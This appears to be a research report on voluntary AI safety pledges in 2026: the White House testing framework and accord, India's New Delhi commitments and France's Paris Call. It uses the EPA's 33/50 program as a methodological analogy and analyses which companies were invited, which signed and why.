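In the 33/50 program, the joining rates of the first two waves differed by 46 percentage points. If the first wave had cut its releases by 10 points more than otherwise similar companies, the estimated effect of joining would be 10/0.46, or about 22 points.

This works only if the groups are alike and the invitation has no effect except through joining. The groups in the first two waves were not alike, so researchers have to adjust for size and past emissions. The second condition is also doubtful, because a chief executive who got a letter from EPA about mercury might have ordered cuts without signing anything.

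Economists included the invitation as one factor in statistical models of who joined. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) expected a first-wave invitation, emissions, government inspections and local environmental activism to make participation more likely. They then tested whether participation was associated with lower releases after allowing for such differences.

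### Disagreement about the effect

The studies reached different conclusions, partly because they compared different groups. Khanna and Damon corrected for firms' choice to join and still found that participating chemical firms cut their releases more than others did.

Vidovic and Khanna found no effect. They studied 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 parent companies, all of which had joined. After adjustment, facilities that had made their own commitments to EPA did no better than those that had not. They concluded that programmes without rewards or penalties are unlikely to work and may amount to greenwash.

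That conclusion seems too strong for the comparison behind it. If a chief executive joined and then ordered cuts at every plant, the plants with their own commitments would do no better than the rest, even though the programme had worked. The result is better evidence that a plant's own promise added little to its parent company's.

Other studies of facilities also disagree. According to Vidovic and Khanna, a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran had results consistent with theirs, although it assumed that every facility of a participating company took part. They report that an early version of Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012) found a significant decline in releases at participating facilities. That version also included facilities whose parent companies had never joined, which makes it a broader test of the programme but brings differences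 between companies that join and companies that don't back into the comparison.

Data revisions can also undermine a study's argument. In their 1994 article, Arora and Cason argued that the programme had changed companies' behaviour. Releases of the targeted chemicals had fallen more slowly than those of other chemicals before it began (16% against 24%) and faster afterwards. In EPA's final figures, which use a consistent list of chemicals, releases of the targeted chemicals were already falling slightly faster before the programme (15% against 14%). The gap still widened a great deal after 1990, but these figures don't show the reversal that Arora and Cason relied on.

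*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, a later study by McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, examined how companies reduced pollution instead of how much they released. It found that 33/50 increased the adoption of pollution-reduction measures, in some cases even after the programme had ended, but could also steer participants towards less desirable ones. There is decent evidence that the programme had some effect, but no agreement on how much of the fall in pollution it caused.

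### What carries over to AI pledges

EPA's procedure would be easy to copy. The agency started from a list of eligible companies, wrote to a named person at each, recorded the date, and said in advance what would happen to companies that did not join. A letter to the chief executive also avoids the doubt about whether a company was invited that arises when an official raises a pledge informally.

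The statistical method would work poorly for AI pledges, mainly because there are so few developers. Suppose the White House rubric were applied to 12 signatories and 12 other developers, and scores varied as much as they did among the sixteen companies in the study, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 8 points, so a gap smaller than about 16 points could easily be chance. Using early invitation to estimate the effect, with the same 46-percentage-point difference in joining rates as in 33/50, would raise that threshold to about 34 points. A closed invitation might lower it somewhat, since no company can join at launch without being asked, but only a very large effect would be detectable.

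AI also lacks anything like the Toxics Release Inventory. Economists could compare participants with non-participants because both had to report the same quantities, in pounds, every year. Compliance with a pledge to empower safety teams has no such common unit, and most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. Developers also watch one another closely. If one publishes a safety framework because of a pledge, a rival outside the pledge may copy it, and comparing the two would then miss the pledge's influence on both. Arora and Cason suspected such spillovers in 33/50, where non-participants also sped up their cuts.

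None of this matters for establishing whether a particular company refused. That requires no statistical model, only a record with four entries for each company:

- **Date asked.** This shows whether the company had time to decide before the announcement. For Apple, a request from before July 2023 would rule out the possibility that the White House waited until the company had a generative product.
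- **Text offered.** The White House changed the scope of its pledge between rounds, and companies in Seoul signed two different promises. A company that declined one version may never have seen the other.
- **Reply.** The entry should be yes, no or no answer, with a date, because many companies in 33/50 took months to commit.
- **Reason.** This should be in the company's own words, or the entry should say that it gave none. EPA's published totals have nothing of this kind.

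The convener would also have to confirm that the record was complete, because a company missing from a partial record may still have been asked.

Officials might object that companies would avoid early talks if a refusal were certain to become public. A convener could address much of that concern by publishing the dates and texts of invitations immediately and withholding the replies and reasons for a year. Until then, readers would still know which non-signatories had been invited.

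## The White House testing framework and accord of 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration made two voluntary arrangements with AI developers but published no list of the companies it invited to join either one. The first is a framework under which developers can let the government test powerful models before release. The White House also withheld the framework's text. The second is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29. Judging by published summaries, joining one did not oblige a company to join the other.

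### The order of June 2

The framework stems from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The official text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, he gave the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to design the framework, along with a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can:

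- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the date when the developer plans to give the model to those partners. Press reports often describe it as the last 30 days before public release, but the public would wait longer than that if a developer used the whole period and then released the model to its partners first. Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as creating a mandatory licence for new models.

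Developers still had reasons to cooperate. According to Forlini, the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls in June, which effectively took both models off the market until the company and officials had strengthened their security. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that at the end of that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually. The article also cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks companies cannot really decline once the White House considers a model a national security risk. If she is right, a company's participation is poor evidence that it likes the framework.

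Trump had postponed signing a draft of the order in May after a few rich technology executives objected. One worry, which Fortune (2026) attributed to Politico's reporting, was that a future administration might easily make the voluntary procedure mandatory. The delay seems to have changed very little, since *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the draft Politico published on May 22.

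### The meeting of August 4

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. At least three companies therefore knew the rough terms before the White House presented them to a larger group.

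That presentation took place the next day, at a meeting hosted by the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The Information reported that the administration had invited staff from major technology companies, including the three that had seen the draft, to review the completed version. One of its sources said the invitation also mentioned next steps for the framework and an unspecified related event. This invitation was closer to a request to join than an invitation to a White House lunch is, because the guests were there to discuss the terms.

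Accounts of who attended the meeting differ somewhat. Forlini's sources named Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Gao adds Google and puts the total at more than ten. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Some companies may have attended only part of the meeting, or the source may have used "handful" loosely.

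*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations. That does not rule out the smaller companies Forlini mentions, but none of these reports names one. They don't name Amazon or xAI either, so it is unknown whether the White House invited those two.

Nolan gives the fullest account of the terms. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present national security risks, although her source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees have only limited use of it.

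Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to this arrangement. There seems to be no public list of participating companies, so outsiders know less about it than about the 2023 White House pledge, whose signatories were public.

### Why the framework stayed private

The administration doesn't seem to have explained why it decided not to publish. Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside researchers or something else.

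Security is a good reason to classify the benchmarks and thresholds. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which capabilities worry the NSA most. But Constantin reports that the framework itself is not classified, so the White House could presumably have published a version that explained how to apply and how officials would protect a submitted model, while keeping the tests secret.

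People with different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the administration is heading toward a more burdensome approach than Biden's, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

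In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. According to Stan, the coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. The White House does not seem to have replied publicly. According to Gao, it had confirmed in August that it would disclose the details only to the companies at the meeting.

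### Whether secrecy favours incumbents

A company that has read the framework can plan a release around it, because it knows how finished the model has to be, roughly how long the review will take and what its staff can do in the meantime. It can also help choose the trusted partners, some of which may become paying customers. A startup that relies on press reports could easily get its schedule wrong.

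Nolan also reports a worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models. If the framework covers only closed models, no open model can qualify as one, however safe it is.

Staying outside has advantages too. A company outside doesn't have to hand over an unreleased model, restrict its own engineers' access to it or delay its launch. Nolan notes that excluding open models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles.

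Buyers will probably determine which side gains more. The companies that saw the terms first have an advantage if hospitals, banks and federal agencies treat a completed review as a recommendation. If buyers ignore it, taking part is mostly a burden on the incumbents.

### Whether a company outside the room could take part

On paper, a company could take part without an invitation. Trump's order describes a framework for "AI developers" and does not limit it to companies officials had invited. Any developer could presumably write to the government and ask whether its model qualifies.

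In practice, a company that wanted to volunteer would have had trouble knowing whom to contact. Gao reports that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge of dealing with companies, and that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were jointly leading the work. The company would also have been volunteering for terms it had not read, without knowing whether its model was above the threshold. The framework therefore works like an invitation-only program, although nothing in the order requires that.

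Gao, citing two people familiar with the meeting, reports that administration advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The order contains no such exclusion. It defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities, regardless of whether the developer plans to release the weights. Officials must have added the exclusion while preparing the framework, and they could presumably lift it without a new order.

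The exclusion applies to models rather than companies. Gao describes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as the industry's open-weight camp, and all three were at the meeting. A company that makes both kinds of model could still submit its closed ones. A developer that releases only open weights has nothing to submit and could not have taken part even if invited, so it would be wrong to call it a holdout. Nolan found that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

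The restriction is a little odd technically. Before release, an open-weight model sits on the developer's servers like a closed one, so officials could test it the same way. The result would arguably matter more, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Nolan points out that the restriction also appears to exclude the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Perhaps officials assumed that Chinese companies would never give the NSA an unreleased model.

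### The accord of September 29

Trump and six executives signed the accord eight weeks after the framework meeting, on the day of the White House lunch. The White House had not confirmed the lunch in advance, but Deccan Chronicle's *AI Bosses Head to White House as Safety Pressure Builds* (2026) relayed a CNN report that Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman would attend. All three signed, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk for xAI.

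Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the closest summary of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
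2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Stan notes that the accord has no penalties and no timeline. Signing also required fairly little change from the six companies, since they had already adopted several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

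The people involved disagreed about how much they had achieved. Trump compared the document to a constitution, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

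### Two names for one document

Some reports, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) also uses that name in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, and welcomes the document but thinks it leaves questions open. Deutscher, Mascellino and Basu call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name associated with the document Trump posted on Truth Social.

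These are almost certainly the same document. Duball lists the same six companies and four points, and both he and Deutscher quote the phrase "robust internal controls". None of these reports describes a second agreement. The reason for the two names is less clear. On the day of the lunch, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the White House may have chosen the accord's title. The other name may have come from the companies' draft or a heading in the text. "Accord" is the safer name because the White House still used it in December.

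The reports also differ about the length, which Basu gives as one page and Mascellino as two. Mascellino was counting a page of signatures.

### How companies recruited one another

Gold traced the accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping. In Stan's retelling, Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang for the executives' next meeting with Trump. After that, Zuckerberg circulated his draft and Huang looked for support. Gold had one source for this, and two others confirmed it. Politico's Owen Dahlkamp and Gabby Miller then confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

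All the sources are anonymous, and the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Still, the accounts agree on the main points, and Zuckerberg's public remarks are consistent with them. He told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could come to.

Three years after the White House left him out of its meeting with AI executives, Zuckerberg apparently wrote the first draft of a White House pledge himself, and another signatory recruited others to sign it. This suggests that companies, as well as governments, help choose the members of a pledge.

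Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials and Huang helped shape the text before the lunch. If Huang looked for support only among the guests, the guest list limited who could join, and the executives decided which guests to approach. A developer who was not at the lunch would have had little chance of signing that day, even if neither the White House nor Meta objected to its joining.

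Being asked by a competitor is also different from being asked by a government. Microsoft might hesitate to sign a text written by Meta, while a company that depends on Nvidia's chips might find it awkward to turn Huang down. A company that drafts its own pledge can also choose promises it already keeps. But the organizers also approached people beyond the administration's friends. Amodei signed, though Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down.

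A freedom-of-information request, which worked in Britain for the San Francisco conference, would also be less useful here. The equivalent American law covers federal agencies, so it could not be used to obtain a draft that Zuckerberg sent to another chief executive from his own account.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The table compares the two companies with the six signatories.

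| Company | Reported at the August 4 meeting | Guest at the lunch | Signed the accord | Listed at a follow-up meeting on December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Sundar Pichai | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Jensen Huang | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Greg Brockman | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Not named | Elon Musk | Yes | As SpaceX |
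| Microsoft | Yes | Satya Nadella | No | No |
| Amazon | Not named | Jeff Bezos | No | No |

Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have said publicly whether they were asked to sign, and neither do the White House, Meta or Nvidia. Stan's account of the drafting does not identify the people who received Zuckerberg's draft or the guests Huang approached.

Some evidence suggests that both men had the chance to sign. They were in the building when the other executives agreed to the accord, and both ran or had run companies that Huang would naturally think of when looking for support. The evidence is weaker for Apple in 2023, which had no known contact with the White House about that year's pledge. But most of the 31 guests did not sign, and probably nobody asked all of them to. Huang may also have wanted only a show of approval from guests who were not going to sign.

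The organizers may also have intended the accord for a smaller group. This is a weak explanation, because the accord is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 White House pledge and the Seoul commitments, which also concerned frontier models. Nvidia, chiefly a chipmaker, was the less obvious choice. Still, the organizers may have wanted just the best-known developers, plus Nvidia because Huang was helping them.

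If the companies were asked to sign, they may have had reasons other than opposition for not doing so. The state dinner was only the week before the lunch, so they had a few days at most to study a draft. The fourth layer involves an independent board committee, and a chief executive might well want to consult the board before promising that. Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so he may not have been the right person to commit the company. Since the accord has no penalties and includes much that large developers already do, a refusal on principle would be a bit surprising.

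The status of both companies is therefore unknown. Stan's headline, that Zuckerberg drafted the accord "but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign", is accurate, though the "but" suggests that they chose not to.

The White House had been more open about the guest list for an earlier pledge. In February 2026 an official described who would attend a March 4 event at which technology companies would promise to pay for the electricity their data centers use. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Summons Amazon, Google, Meta to Sign Power-Cost Pledge* (2026) reported that the White House expected Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, and that xAI, Oracle and OpenAI were also on the invitation list. Because the stated purpose of the event was to sign the pledge, an invitation amounted to a request to sign, and a listed company that stayed away would have had to explain why. Nobody can tell whether Microsoft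 or Amazon turned down a similar request in September.

### Signatories up to December 2026

No company is known to have joined the accord since the lunch. On December 3 members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. The White House named SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gave the same six names three days later. Musk signed for xAI and also runs SpaceX, so these are presumably the original signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. A new signatory that missed the meeting would not appear on the list, but the White House would have had good reason to announce one.

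By then, 65 days had passed since the signing. In 2023, the White House took 53 days to add eight companies to its first seven. The difference may mean that other companies were less interested this time, or that nobody was recruiting them.

At the December meeting, the six companies agreed to deadlines that the accord had lacked. They are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will aim to have its board committee review its compliance.

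Other companies have no published way to join. Mascellino's summary of the text mentions no procedure for new signatories, and Zuckerberg's remark about the whole industry was a general welcome like those officials gave in 2023. If a developer did join after January, the six original companies would already have written the scheme's first standards.

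## The New Delhi commitments and the Paris Call

India and France also announced AI pledges in 2026, India seven months before the White House accord and France six weeks after it. Each government listed companies from its own country or region alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither list is just a selection of the most advanced developers.

### The New Delhi commitments

On February 19, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in the capital. He described two promises, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Companies will share "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, which should give governments better evidence for policy on jobs and skills. They will also strengthen their tests of how well AI systems work across languages and cultures,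 especially in the Global South. The commitments are separate from the summit's declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

Neither of the two New Delhi commitments has much to do with severe risks, although Fortune (2026) covered them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". Multilingual testing could reveal that a model's safeguards are weaker in Hindi than in English. But Vaishnaw said the purpose was for AI to work effectively everywhere, and a company could serve that purpose by testing accuracy alone. As he described them, neither commitment concerns dangerous capabilities or the decision to release a model. A company's absence from the list of signatories is therefore very weak evidence about its stance on safety, even if it refused to sign.

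It is also hard to be sure who is absent. Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine participants: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The list may be incomplete, because the article uses the word "includes" and Vaishnaw introduced the Indian companies with "such as". These names come from press reports, and it is unclear whether the Indian government has published a full list.

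Press reports can also get the names wrong. Outlook Business quotes Vaishnaw as naming "Bharatjan" and "Yani", presumably mishearings of BharatGen and Gnani. A list based on that article alone would include two companies that don't exist and omit two real signatories.

Vaishnaw spoke of "leading frontier AI companies along with our own AI companies", Asianet Newsable reported. He thus set the Indian companies apart by nationality rather than by the capability of their models. It is unknown how officials chose these four or whether they asked other Indian developers.

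He probably wanted Indian companies to sign because he presented the pledge as the start of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", which would have sounded odd if every signatory had been American. There may also have been a practical reason, since a developer that works in Indian languages can help to test models in them.

None of the nine companies is Chinese. Fortune reports that on the sidelines of the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that is meant to counter China's AI efforts. Indian officials may not have wanted a Chinese company to sign that week, but it is unknown whether they asked any.

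### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace on November 9, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had reported that he was inviting practitioners, researchers and people from industry, many of them apparently European. Participants then agreed on a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

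*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Black Forest Labs is a German maker of image generators, Domyn is an Italian developer, Sakana AI is a Japanese developer, and Synthesia is a British company that sells AI-generated video presenters.

Of the ten companies on Macron's list, only Mistral has its headquarters in France, although Hugging Face has French founders. Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia are based elsewhere in Europe, bringing the European total to four. Companies from the host country made up four of the nine names reported from New Delhi, all six signatories in Washington and two of the sixteen in Seoul in 2024.

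The opening of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork. The complete text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and its three main commitments are:

1. **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over models. Signatories will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
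2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks are known. They will also build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
3. **Warning.** Signatories will share information about serious incidents and work towards rapid alert systems. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

In the second commitment, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but want to address it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". That wording probably made the text easier to sign for Hugging Face, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all of which publish open models or help others to do so. The shutdown promise also requires less of them than it seems to, because a developer has no control over copies of a model that others have downloaded.

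### Two versions of the list

Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, and Norway) and the same ten companies as Stanciuc does. It adds four civil society organizations: LawZero (founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, and Ifri (a French foreign policy institute).

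The Dutch government's copy, published the next morning, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists only nine companies, with Sakana AI missing, and no civil society organizations.

Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list is more likely a clerical slip than a late change of mind. The list also omits all four civil society organizations, and Stanciuc still counted ten companies that evening. But a reader with only the Dutch list could not tell Sakana AI from a company that had never signed.

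The text also differs slightly between copies. The French and Dutch copies include verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results", while the Canadian copy omits the word from the same sentence. Someone was evidently still editing the text around the time of the signing. The signatories refer to the consensus in "today's discussions", but they can hardly have negotiated the whole document in one day, so some must have seen a draft earlier. It is not known which companies received one.

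### Who took part and who may still join

Macron wrote that about 50 people took part in Paris and by video, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the largest AI laboratories. Stanciuc names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. All three companies signed. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign.

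Macron's written claim that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities looks too broad, because Bessent's government did not adopt the text. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the priorities as independent public assessment of risks, better sharing of alerts, and accountability for developers. Bessent may have supported them in the discussion, and an executive who joined the call could likewise have supported them without the company adopting the text.

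The Canadian list has 20 signatories, counting governments, companies and civil society organizations. If each sent one person, about 30 participants did not represent a signatory. Most of them may have been researchers and officials with no company to commit, so this figure is weak evidence of how many companies declined.

The Prime Minister of Canada noted above the text that it "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated", though the note gives no conditions and no address for applying. This is more than the White House offered in September, but less than the EU, which provided a form and a public e-mail address. The Dutch list has three extra governments but no new companies, which suggests that at least governments were able to join after the first announcement.

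### The five missing American companies

Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are on neither version of the list. Neither France nor any of the five seems to have said publicly whether France asked them to sign, and none of the companies is known to have given a reason for not signing.

The three company executives whom Stanciuc names would be enough to justify Macron's reference to the leaders of the largest laboratories, so the phrase does not show that Google was on the call.

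The note about new endorsements matters from November 9 onwards, because all five companies have staff who follow such announcements and any of them could have phoned the Élysée. If they still have not signed in a year, "unexplained non-signature" will be a reasonable label. It is too early to use it now, since a large company's lawyers could easily need more than a month to review a text that mentions binding standards, liability and incident reporting.

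### Criticism of the text and of the list

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak. The wording supports this, since it sets no deadlines or penalties, and no common limit beyond which a model would be too dangerous to release. The Seoul signatories had at least promised to set their own thresholds and publish them by a fixed date.

The promise on outside testing is especially loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives few outside evaluators access today could plausibly argue that it already complies.

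Another passage is stricter and commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized, under those authorities' oversight. How much this requires depends on the country, and it requires nothing where there are no such standards.

The list of signatories has drawn less criticism than the text. Stanciuc mentions, more as an observation than a complaint, that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. It is reasonable to criticize the absence of Google and Meta, because an alert system works only if the companies where incidents happen belong to it. Their absence therefore matters more for the third commitment than for a general statement of principle. It also matters whether they refused or France did not invite them.

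Some of the companies on the list are also an odd fit. The developers' promises concern frontier models, and few people would call Synthesia's video presenters frontier models. Adobe and Salesforce were an odd fit for the same reason in the White House's second round in 2023.

### Companies that signed in one capital but not the other

The White House accord and the Paris Call are unusually easy to compare because they are 41 days apart and both involve internal controls, outside evaluation and independent oversight of a company's safety work. The table shows the main international developers, with the New Delhi names for context.

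| Company | New Delhi, February | Washington, September | Paris, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Named | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Named | Signed | No |
| Meta | Named | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | Not named | Signed | No |
| xAI | Not named | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | Named | No | Signed |
| Mistral | Not named | No | Signed |
| Hugging Face | Not named | No | Signed |
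| Cohere | Not named | No | Signed |
| Amazon | Not named | No | No |

Fourteen companies signed in Washington or Paris, including four Paris signatories not in the table. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in both. If every absence counted as a refusal, eight companies would have rejected the accord and four the Paris Call, all within six weeks of accepting another safety pledge.

These crossings show that none of the twelve companies had a policy of refusing all safety pledges in the autumn of 2026, since a company with such a policy would be on neither list. The short interval strengthens this inference, because a company's policy is much less likely to change in six weeks than in the years between some of the earlier pledges.

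Comparing who signed each pledge can't separate the remaining explanations. Google would be missing from the Paris list whether nobody had asked it to sign, it objected to the passage on national authorities, or its lawyers needed more time.

Google's and Meta's responses to other pledges slightly narrow the possible reasons for their absence from the Paris Call. Both reportedly joined the New Delhi commitments, so they don't avoid every pledge organized by a foreign government, although the Indian one required little of its signatories. Each has also signed at least one EU code, so neither rejects every European text. Meta may have objected to the Paris Call's wording on standards, since it refused to sign the EU code for general-purpose AI, but that explanation is less plausible for Google, which signed the code.

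xAI and Nvidia have both signed the Seoul commitments, so they too have accepted a pledge from foreign governments, if some time ago. xAI also accepted the EU code's chapter on safety, the subject closest to the Paris Call. French officials may not have thought of Nvidia, a chipmaker, as a developer.

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face all signed in Paris although the United States did not, so the government's decision can't explain in general why American companies held back. It could still have influenced a company that was particularly anxious to stay on good terms with the White House.

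Microsoft stands out among the companies that signed only in Paris because its chief executive was at the White House lunch. In Paris it promised some outside evaluation and independent oversight. It could still have objected to the accord without contradicting that promise, because the accord's demands for an auditor and a board committee have fewer qualifications. Or perhaps nobody asked Microsoft to sign the accord.

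Mistral and Cohere may never have been considered in Washington, where American executives recruited one another. Hugging Face may be absent because of its role as a platform, but not because of its nationality.

Hugging Face is missing from many earlier lists, but its Paris signature shows that it has no permanent policy against signing pledges. The signature doesn't show whether it would have signed in 2023, because the company could have changed its mind over three years, and the Paris text is more favorable to open models.

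Amazon is the only company in the table that signed in neither New Delhi nor Paris. It had signed voluntary AI pledges in 2023 and 2024, but the two lists from autumn 2026 leave open the possibility that it had stopped.
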